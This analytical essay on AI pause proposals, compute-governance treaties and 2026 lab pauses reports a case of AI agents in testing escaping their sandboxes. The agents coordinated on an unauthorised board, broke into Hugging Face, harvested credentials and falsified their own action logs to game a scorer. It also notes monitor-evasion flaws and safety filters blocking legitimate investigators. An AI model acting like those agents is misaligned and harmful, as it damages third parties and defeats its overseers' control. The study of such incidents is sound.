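Researchers disagree about how far distributed training can go. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* argues that a large training run doesn't need a single site, contrary to the conventional view. It describes companies linking data centres near power plants that each have a few hundred megawatts to spare. That would hardly help anyone avoid inspection, since even 100 megawatts can power about 140,000 H100s, not counting cooling. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* likewise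 argues that a government could easily watch the few companies that own large numbers of chips, and that each site would still be too big to hide.

The longer-term prospects for verification are worse. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research showing that large-scale training can now work with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. If so, the slow cables meant to prevent training may not do so for long. The paper warns that large training runs could become undetectable within a decade. It also quotes a critic, Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so nobody could govern it without controlling computers in general.

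*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* accepts that developers might arrange their hardware to avoid registration. It recommends tracking chips, investigating finances, rewarding or protecting informants, and limiting a cluster's memory as well as its speed. The draft treaty already has a memory limit. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that anyone who attempted such evasion would be highly unlikely to keep it secret.

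MIRI could be right about the next few years even if *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is right about the next decade. MIRI's argument is also stronger for companies than for states, because financial investigators and informants can find a company's hidden chips, but a government can classify the records and threaten the informants.

### Progress that a register can't stop

Falling training costs, which worried Matthew Barnett in 2023, would weaken the 16-chip limit every year. At the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues assume, a model that takes 16 chips two years to train at first would take them nine days after four years:

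731 days ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 9 days

This would happen if the ban on research failed completely. If the ban only slowed progress, the limit would last longer, but the Coalition Technical Body would probably still have to lower it eventually. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another discovery like that could make a legal cluster dangerous before inspectors had time to react.

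A limit on training also does little to restrict the computing power used to run models afterwards, which is why Aguirre wanted to cap running speed as well. The MIRI draft lets people run existing models as much as they like. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, from Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that reasoning models and distributed training both undermine compute thresholds. Ball thinks thresholds were acceptable for Biden's order, which mainly got a few companies to talk to the government, but would probably be ineffective in a law that imposed real costs on developers.

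In August 2025, MIRI thought existing models didn't seem able to do enough AI research to pose a serious problem for the treaty. That judgment soon became outdated. In June 2026, Anthropic said Claude was writing more than 80% of its merged code, and in September OpenAI announced an "automated research intern". Neither company claims that AI can do its research unaided, but a treaty signed now would need much closer monitoring of how people use existing models than MIRI planned for.

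*The Closing Window* explains why a treaty that comes too late might be unenforceable. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but a few chips are enough to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive. If a government said it had deleted a dangerous model, other governments couldn't check that it hadn't kept a copy. They would then have to monitor every small cluster that could run the model.

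The same paper rates how easily governments could undo each setback. A refusal to admit inspectors could be reversed, but algorithmic progress or the release of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse. The paper therefore recommends preparing to restrain AI before deciding whether to do so. Opponents of a pause today could accept much of that advice, since chip tracking also helps enforce export controls. However, if a future treaty is announced, governments that expect strict limits on chips may start hoarding them.

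AI could also help people cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that can withstand a highly capable AI adversary.

### The comparison with nuclear inspections

Nuclear treaties show that states will sometimes accept very intrusive checks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals on equipment and material. Under the START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, inspected each other's missile sites hundreds of times in the first few years and shared data from missile tests. Governments also monitor some private businesses continuously. Every commercial nuclear plant in America has two resident federal inspectors, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without an inspector on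 site.

In some ways, AI chips would be easier to control than nuclear material. The most advanced ones come from a few factories, wear out or become obsolete within a few years, and use a lot of electricity in large clusters. But plutonium, unlike a trained model, can't be copied, and inspectors can weigh it to see whether any is missing. Large data centres also have far more civilian uses than uranium enrichment plants, so a country would give up much more by closing them.

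The record of nuclear inspections is mixed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, while North Korea joined, left and then tested a bomb. Most people would still call the treaty a success, but by MIRI's reasoning, an AI treaty with the same record would be a catastrophic failure, because a single uncontrolled superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone.

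A treaty with a more modest goal might be easier to verify. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. Governments could similarly begin by limiting sites with more than 10,000 chips, where satellites and inspectors have a good chance of catching violations. Such a treaty could slow the largest developers for a few years. That might be enough for someone who wants a short pause, but not for MIRI, which wants a halt that could last for decades.

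### Whether states would sign, and punish cheats

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They also list its drawbacks: people would have to do without useful AI, industry and investors would take losses, secrets might leak to inspectors, and America would lose its lead. An administration that calls winning the race "non-negotiable" would find losing that lead especially hard to accept. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says its authors are not policymakers and are "not well-versed in international law".

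Some critics fear that enforcement would lead to tyranny. The drafters concede that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, but argue that a race could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. This is a strong reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is far off, like Sriram Krishnan at the White House, would mostly see the drawbacks of surveillance.

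MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt the whole treaty at once. Its summary describes a gradual path in which America and China first start tracking their own chips and promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between officials and tell each other about major training runs. Later, they would negotiate limits and test the inspections together. The talks that began in 2026 are much closer to the start of this path than to the end. MIRI points out that governments often refuse a policy until a crisis suddenly makes it acceptable. But negotiators worked on START I intermittently for nine years, and a treaty written in a hurry after a disaster could easily be a bad one.

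Smaller countries would have good reasons to join, because only members could own large clusters or buy chips, and outsiders would face sanctions. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter countries that refused to sign. This is plausible for most of the world if both America and China belong to the coalition. The coalition would fail without China, since Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

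The draft is weakest at dealing with cheating by America or China. A member accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Another member could then request a surprise inspection, with access within 24 hours of approval. But the Executive Council, which would include both America and China, would have to approve the inspection unanimously, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, MIRI's model for these inspections, avoids this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

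A country that couldn't get an inspection approved could still act alone. The draft allows members to respond to credible evidence of a superintelligence project with sanctions, then sabotage, and, as a last resort, military strikes on the hardware. They would have to limit harm to civilians, explain publicly what they were targeting, and stop once the threat was over. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters first and could still face attack if it started building superintelligence. Under the treaty, each country would at least know what would provoke an attack, unlike in the standoff described in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

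The draft cites Iran as a precedent. The United Nations imposed sanctions over its nuclear programme, the United States and Israel reportedly sabotaged its centrifuges with a computer worm called Stuxnet, and both countries bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Those were attacks by nuclear-armed states on a country without nuclear weapons. China and the United States could not bomb each other's data centres without risking nuclear war. Each government would have to decide whether to take that risk on possibly mistaken evidence of a secret training run. If neither believed the other would act, the threat of force would do little to deter either from cheating.

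## 2026: whether AI incidents showed the danger critics had asked for

Two opponents of the 2023 letter had said what would count as a reason to stop. LeCun thought a company should stop deploying a product if a small trial did real harm. Ng approved of caution where there was a plausible path to harm that would be hard to reverse, but he saw no plausible way for an AI system to escape human control in the coming decades. AI agents are models with access to tools, so they can run programs and take many steps without a person directing each one. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, though nobody had told them to attack it.

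### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret code as proof. OpenAI said in its technical report on the incident that it had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer that should have cut it off from the internet and from the other agents. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to customers with its safeguards on. The other, which did most of the hacking, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release.

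Persistence mattered because some of the tests were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tests had never been solved by any of the company's models, and those 198 made up 93% of the tests that agents discussed with one another during the attack. Agents that got stuck started looking for ways to cheat and came into contact with each other as they did.

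OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, study the incident at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents put their own tests at risk to run experiments whose results might help the others.

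Hugging Face's staff inferred that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues disagreed, because the agents had already worked out how to produce the secret codes. The agents' written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained a code and reject it if they had cheated. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scoring program. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

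Several agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," but carried on after another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part, and one called the intrusion "clearly unethical". Many agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small.

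The investigation had limits. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts. OpenAI set the period the investigators could study and could remove confidential details from their report. One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted outside investigators to have the same access and independence as the US agency that investigates air crashes, by law if necessary. That would be better, but Hugging Face's own records confirm that the attack happened and was large.

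### The harm, and six weeks of missed signs

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's dataset servers. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords and keys for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging system. They also used an account and an application belonging to customers of two other companies.

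They did much less damage than that access would have allowed. Hugging Face found that they had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and call in outside specialists, and it informed the police.

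Hugging Face published that disclosure on 16 July without knowing whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began. By then agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and this activity set off the alarm.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several signs the company missed or failed to act on. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call let the tests continue. On 5 July, after an outage, the security team discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. The team repaired it, which happened to wipe the message board. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents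 had a new board running the next day.

During those weeks OpenAI was also training the research model that later led the attack. The training rewarded cheating, and the model cheated more often as training went on. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to cheat in the tests. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security had.

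### Other incidents and tests

Hugging Face was one of several victims. Anadolu Agency reported in July that three of Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly, some as early as April. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. These breaches are weaker evidence than the July attack that models will work around barriers, because the faulty set-up made them easier, but they support the complaint that AI companies are careless about security.

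That October, *Halloween 2026* (2026), in Ng's newsletter The Batch, collected more cases. OpenAI agents had left around 18,000 posts on an old German wiki for programmers, where they shared answers to research tasks and ways around OpenAI's network restrictions. In June, another OpenAI agent had gained non-public access to an Australian government service that reports statistics on Medicare, the public health scheme. Agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all acted beyond what their developers intended, and some had taken over accounts and spent real money. One company's bad management can't fully explain the same kind of trouble at four companies with different models and staff.

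The models were also becoming better at cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level on its scale of dangerous abilities. It had released its first model at the level below, "High", seven months earlier. OpenAI assigned the rating itself, and a company may gain customers by calling its product powerful. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has no product to sell, tested Astra in simulated networks with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests caused no real harm, but they suggest that the newer model was more than four times as likely to overstep without those safeguards.

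In biology, the best experiment favoured the sceptics. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of novices working in a biology laboratory with and without help from AI models, and found no significant difference on their main measure. Biological weapons are among the dangers that supporters of compute caps cite most often, and one might have expected models that do well in written biology tests to help more at the bench. But the models dated from mid-2025, and a trial can miss a modest benefit if few beginners finish the work either way. The trial also tested only beginners, so it can't show how much the models would help a trained biologist.

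By late 2026, the evidence of danger was strongest in cybersecurity, where people can usually repair the damage, and much weaker in biology, where they might not be able to. This difference matters more for Ng's standard than for LeCun's.

### Did the attack meet LeCun's condition?

LeCun did not think the AI incidents showed this danger. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that the incidents did not worry him. He called them "totally preventable", blamed sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed", and said that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

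On a literal reading, the July attack met half of his condition. The harm was real, since a company lost private data and had to rebuild its systems, and it was small enough to learn from. But it did not come from a trial deployment, because the main attacker was a model that OpenAI never planned to sell, so there was no product to withdraw. LeCun wanted governments to regulate products and leave research alone, and such a rule would have let OpenAI train and test the model exactly as it did. On this point the incident supports the 2023 letter, which was about training.

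LeCun also told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". OpenAI had asked them to break into the software in their tests, not into another company, and some of them noted this before breaking into the company anyway. He was right in a narrower sense, because training rewards a model for its score and the agents went to extraordinary lengths to get one. But in 2023 he had trusted clever developers to give their systems good objectives. OpenAI's researchers are clever and their system was far short of superintelligent, yet they unknowingly rewarded it for cheating.

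LeCun had a better argument in 2023, when he said that machines would have no desire to dominate. Nothing in the agents' messages suggests that they wanted power for its own sake. They collected passwords because passwords might help them pass a test. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" for this reason, arguing that it implies a human motive and hides the real problems, though the article counts three major escapes from sandboxes. Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the agent had not been "running amok". But Hugging Face would have had to rebuild the same servers whatever the agents' motives were. LeCun's point still stands, but it is much less reassuring now that the attack has shown a system can do harm while pursuing a dull goal.

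OpenAI offers two findings that support LeCun by suggesting that the incidents were preventable. In these tests, its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise its systems when OpenAI gave them the instructions and controls that ChatGPT users get. The software it now uses to read agents' reasoning would also have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI had improved that software with hindsight, so the company already knew what behaviour to look for.

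A hundredfold improvement may also be too little for a company that runs so many agents. Suppose the controls cut the share of agents that would attack another system from one in 100 to one in 10,000. If the company ran 30,000 agents that acted independently, the chance of at least one attack would still be about 95%.

The July agents did not act independently, either. One of them started the message board, and hundreds joined.

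LeCun's comparison with early cars assumes that engineers notice a fault and fix it before the next model. OpenAI had six weeks of signs, made one repair, and saw the same behaviour return within days. It did much more after the attack, including pausing part of its training. The process he relies on eventually worked, but only after the agents had harmed another company, and Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did.

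### Ng and the question of escape

The July incident was nothing like the scenario Ng had in mind in 2023, in which an AI as capable as a person outwitted everyone who tried to stop it. The agents competed for shared servers and were wrong about how OpenAI was scoring them. Hugging Face detected them, and once OpenAI knew what was going on, it ended the tests and shut the research model down. This was consistent with Ng's other claim, that people could always switch off the servers if an AI system caused harm.

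But OpenAI did not use the available off switch for nine days because nobody at the company had noticed the attack. The agents also escaped from their sandboxes without being AGI, which Ng had treated as a first step that was decades away. He now has to explain why the later steps are still so distant, when models took several of the earlier ones within about three years by leaving a closed environment, working together, and trying to hide what they had done. No incident has shown agents that could survive a determined effort to shut them down.

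If the next attack comes from a model that anyone can download, shutting that model down will also be harder. OpenAI expects open-source models to match these abilities soon. Nobody could contain such a model, a point Narayanan and Kapoor made in 2023 about much weaker ones.

Ng was not persuaded, and that September he told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science" (quoted in Asianet Newsable, *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*). He accepted that AI brought cybersecurity risks and wanted the industry to concentrate on "practical engineering problems" and better tests. In his Halloween letter in The Batch, he wrote that the field had real problems to solve but that people had long spread fear to win publicity or to influence investors and politicians. His position is consistent with his view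 of recombinant DNA if he thinks the July attack is not evidence about irreversible harm, but it would be easier to accept if he said which result would be.

In 2023, Andreessen asked for a testable hypothesis and for some way to know that a danger zone was near. The incidents suggest a modest hypothesis: an agent that can't complete its task honestly will sometimes break out of its limits and conceal that it did. This could have turned out false, and researchers can test it again on each new model. It doesn't imply that AI will cause extinction, but the incidents are the kind of evidence he said nobody had.

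### A fault to correct or a warning

Some critics doubted that the attack deserved so much attention. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called it "primarily a public-relations story" in the Hindustan Times and compared it with OpenAI's claim in 2019 that its model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full. In his view, a company that calls its technology dangerous is also telling investors that the technology is powerful. The investor Steve Eisman made the bootlegger argument again, telling CNBC that AI companies were trying to "manufacture a crisis" to get regulation that would protect them.

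Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* replied that OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for days and drawn police attention, and that any benefit from looking powerful was unlikely to outweigh the damage. Platformer's argument is stronger, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack first and OpenAI's later account of its own missed alerts was unflattering. OpenAI may still have hoped to gain something from how it told the story. Sam Altman was in Washington within days to press for a quick release of his latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

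Thickstun also argued that the ability to find flaws helps defenders as well as attackers if both have comparable models. Narayanan and Kapoor had the same hope when they recommended helping defenders use AI. AI helped Hugging Face detect the intrusion and analyse in hours what would usually take days. But when its staff gave the attackers' commands to leading commercial models, the safety filters blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from a criminal. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, the open-weight Chinese model, instead. Restrictions on the best models can therefore leave a victim worse equipped than its attacker, which is a drawback of the caution that many pause advocates want.

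The security reading has a good precedent. Schneier compared the attack with the Morris Worm of 1988, a student's experiment that spread out of control and disabled a large part of the early internet. People kept building the internet, engineers set up emergency response teams, and the courts convicted the student. Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the same computer crime law, and said there would have been an international crisis if the model had been Chinese. A commenter on his blog thought prosecutors would struggle to prove intent. If so, the law used to convict the student may not apply to a company whose agents do the same thing without being told to.

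That is a problem for people who regard the attack as an ordinary management failure. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, called it the "responsibility of OpenAI management", according to Forlini. Mark Zuckerberg thought that competition and liability gave laboratories enough reason to be safe. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said that "safety is an engineering problem, not a legal one" and that companies could pause when a system wasn't safe. But liability works only if somebody can hold the company liable. Staff who can pause a system may also fail to do so, as they did at OpenAI after the alert of 27 June.

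Others thought the attack was the evidence that sceptics had been asking for. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and wrote that the abilities of current models made loss of control possible. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, went further in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Gary Marcus, who has criticised language models for years as unreliable and overrated, agreed in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that people were right to be concerned. His view carries some weight because he had no reason to exaggerate what the models could do.

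Both readings fit most of the facts, but they differ over what happens as models improve. If companies can tighten their controls faster than models learn to get round them, the July attack was an early, fixable fault. If they can't, later attacks will look similar but do more damage, and a company may have less than nine days to discover them. The British simulations, in which a newer model overstepped far more often, point towards the second possibility. But they were run without safeguards, so they can't show how well companies' controls will keep up.

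The attack changed public debate more than it changed these critics' minds. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* podcast, the writer Jasmine Sun said that anger about data centres had merged with a new fear of "misaligned agent swarms". Greg Allen had predicted in 2024 that American policy on large training runs would change only after a shock, and the attack was the closest thing to one so far. President Trump nevertheless called concerns about AI "a hoax" and opposed anything that might slow the country in its race with China.

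## 2026: what happened when companies paused

After the incidents of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their training. Five months before the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to stop training if its safeguards fell short.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules for developing dangerous models, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally set safeguards for each level of capability and promised to pause if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place before its models reached that level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

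In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) relies instead on a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside reviews, and includes an appendix on competitors. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer quotes that passage and Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

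This is the lead objection again, but from a company that takes the danger seriously and worries about any careless rival, not only China. It is a fair argument against a long pause by one company, but the new condition would rarely allow any pause. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart".

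Rivals sometimes follow a good example. After Anthropic published the first framework, 11 other companies adopted similar ones, by GovAI's count, although a company gives up far less by writing a policy than by stopping work.

### What stopped, and who decided when to restart

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, kept the appendix on competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless both paused some of their work within weeks.

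| Company | Length | What stopped | What ended the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Two weeks | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Stronger test environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, summer | Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Repairs after agents had attacked its defences |
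| Anthropic, summer | Several weeks | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Mostly resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic, November | At least six weeks | Pretraining of its next model | Due to end in January if Anthropic is satisfied |

In four of the five cases, the training that stopped was reinforcement learning, which comes after a model has learned from an enormous body of text in pretraining.

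Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already decided in early August to delay its next model, Astra, because of its cyber capabilities, and had voluntarily told the government. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause and said its largest run was still on hold while it used smaller ones to test its safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some small experimental runs. It had written the new requirements itself and decided when it had met them.

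In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training again, and this time it also stopped using its frontier models internally. It then set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents used previously unknown flaws to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

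OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day before the disclosure, METR and Redwood Research had reported several new weaknesses from a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

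Anthropic disclosed its summer pauses on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By then its models had broken into three organisations during faulty tests, and its Mythos 5 model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute. OODA Loop reports that Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. Some high-risk training environments stayed closed until staff could review them or update the monitoring tools. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could go back.

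### Pausing when nobody else can check

In 2023, the laboratories' response to the letter suggested that a request alone would not make them stop. The pauses of 2026 show that a company can stop quickly, and will sometimes do so while its rivals continue. But these companies had strong reasons to stop. OpenAI's agents had taken over one of its research clusters, so it needed to make repairs whatever it thought about pausing AI. We can't infer from these cases that a company would stop for a danger it doubted, or that a government could make it stop.

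The pauses also did not show how outsiders could check that a company had stopped. The public heard about Anthropic's summer pauses after most of the training had resumed. In mid-October, two weeks after OpenAI had restarted, anyone relying on its announcements would have thought it was still paused. A competitor deciding whether to stop too would need better information.

Both companies made it harder for their own staff to ignore a warning. Fortune reports that OpenAI's new tools should alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity and trigger an automatic pause if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a similar tool. An automatic pause should prevent a repeat of 27 June, when OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after an alert, although the company can still change the software or the rule whenever it likes.

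### Did rivals gain?

Anthropic's November delay did not stop it from releasing new models. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reported the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 that month. Google was also releasing models quickly, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four frontier models in the Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November.

Neither company's releases can show who gained from the delay, because both had trained these models before it could affect them. How far it set Anthropic back will become clear only when the company's next model comes out, and even then an outsider would have to know when that model would have come out without the delay. The same problem arises with OpenAI, which was preparing to release Astra within days of restarting its largest run, but the runs it had held back longest were for future versions of Astra.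 Companies also time releases to suit their safety tests, spare computing power and competitors' plans.

A pause can shorten a company's lead by no more than the length of the pause. If a rival kept working at full speed while Anthropic did nothing for six weeks, Anthropic would lose about 1.4 months of any lead. That matters between American companies a few months apart, and Amodei called the delay "very substantial". But it is only a fifth of the seven-month average lead over China that Epoch AI measured, and the actual loss was probably smaller because Anthropic kept working on other things. These pauses were too short to test the claim that a long one would give China the lead.

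Anthropic also used the time mainly to protect its model weights from theft and improve the next model's alignment. It moved more staff into security and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The count doesn't show how many of those issues a thief could have used. Still, Jason Matheny had seen the strongest argument in 2023 for using a pause this way.

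### From pausing to pacing

In June, before the July attack, Anthropic had proposed "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Anthropic said a meaningful pause would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries", as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* pointed out that there was no way to confirm that rivals had stopped, no agreed threshold and no body with the standing to call a pause. The same week, OpenAI argued that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

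The word "pacing" caught on after a July letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In August, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, explained in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that it meant companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they had to, rather than a fixed delay. The weakness is that a company under commercial pressure may decide that very little time is enough.

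*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published that September, was the best-known defence of slowing down. Amodei argued that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer because AI was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, agents as misaligned as those in the July attack but more capable could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

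Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. Amodei considered the evaluators key to verification because they could see whether a company was following its own rules during training.

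Amodei thought the 2023 letter had made "little sense" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He wrote that trying to learn about alignment from the models of that period was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas current models were a "gold mine." In 2023, Nora Belrose and Zach Stein-Perlman had made much the same case for waiting. But Amodei overstated how little older models could teach, as his own company's early interpretability work on a tiny model shows.

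The requests of 2023 and 2026 differ most in what companies would have to stop. In 2023, FLI asked companies to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In 2026, Amodei set no capability threshold or minimum length, and said pacing "does not mean halting model training". Yet he hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models became critically capable, which is longer than FLI's minimum. Both wanted outsiders to check what companies were doing and governments to be involved.

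Other executives were far more receptive than they had been in 2023. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*) and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter, endorsed Amodei's call but said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding a model from the public would not have prevented the July attack.

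Mark Zuckerberg relied on competition and liability instead. President Trump refused to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

### A speed limit of 14 days

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law to govern frontier AI. It would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit meant to stop AI from building its own successors without people. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. Anthropic adopted its own waiting period but set it at 14 days. Safety research is exempt, according to Freedom Bunker.

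A waiting period delays progress by less than its full length, because researchers can presumably keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work *s* times as fast. During a wait of *W* days,

days of progress lost = *W* × (1 − 1/*s*)

If the new model doubled their speed, they would lose seven days by waiting 14 days and 45 days by waiting 90. If it made them 20% faster, they would lose about two days with the shorter wait and 15 with the longer one. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would without it. One new model probably adds less than that, so Anthropic may lose only a few days per model under its rule.

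The wait is also meant to give people time to study a model before it helps build the next one. Two weeks is short for that, because OpenAI took six weeks to act properly on the warning signs before the July attack. Amodei said Anthropic might extend the period, but the company went public earlier in November and now has to persuade shareholders as well.

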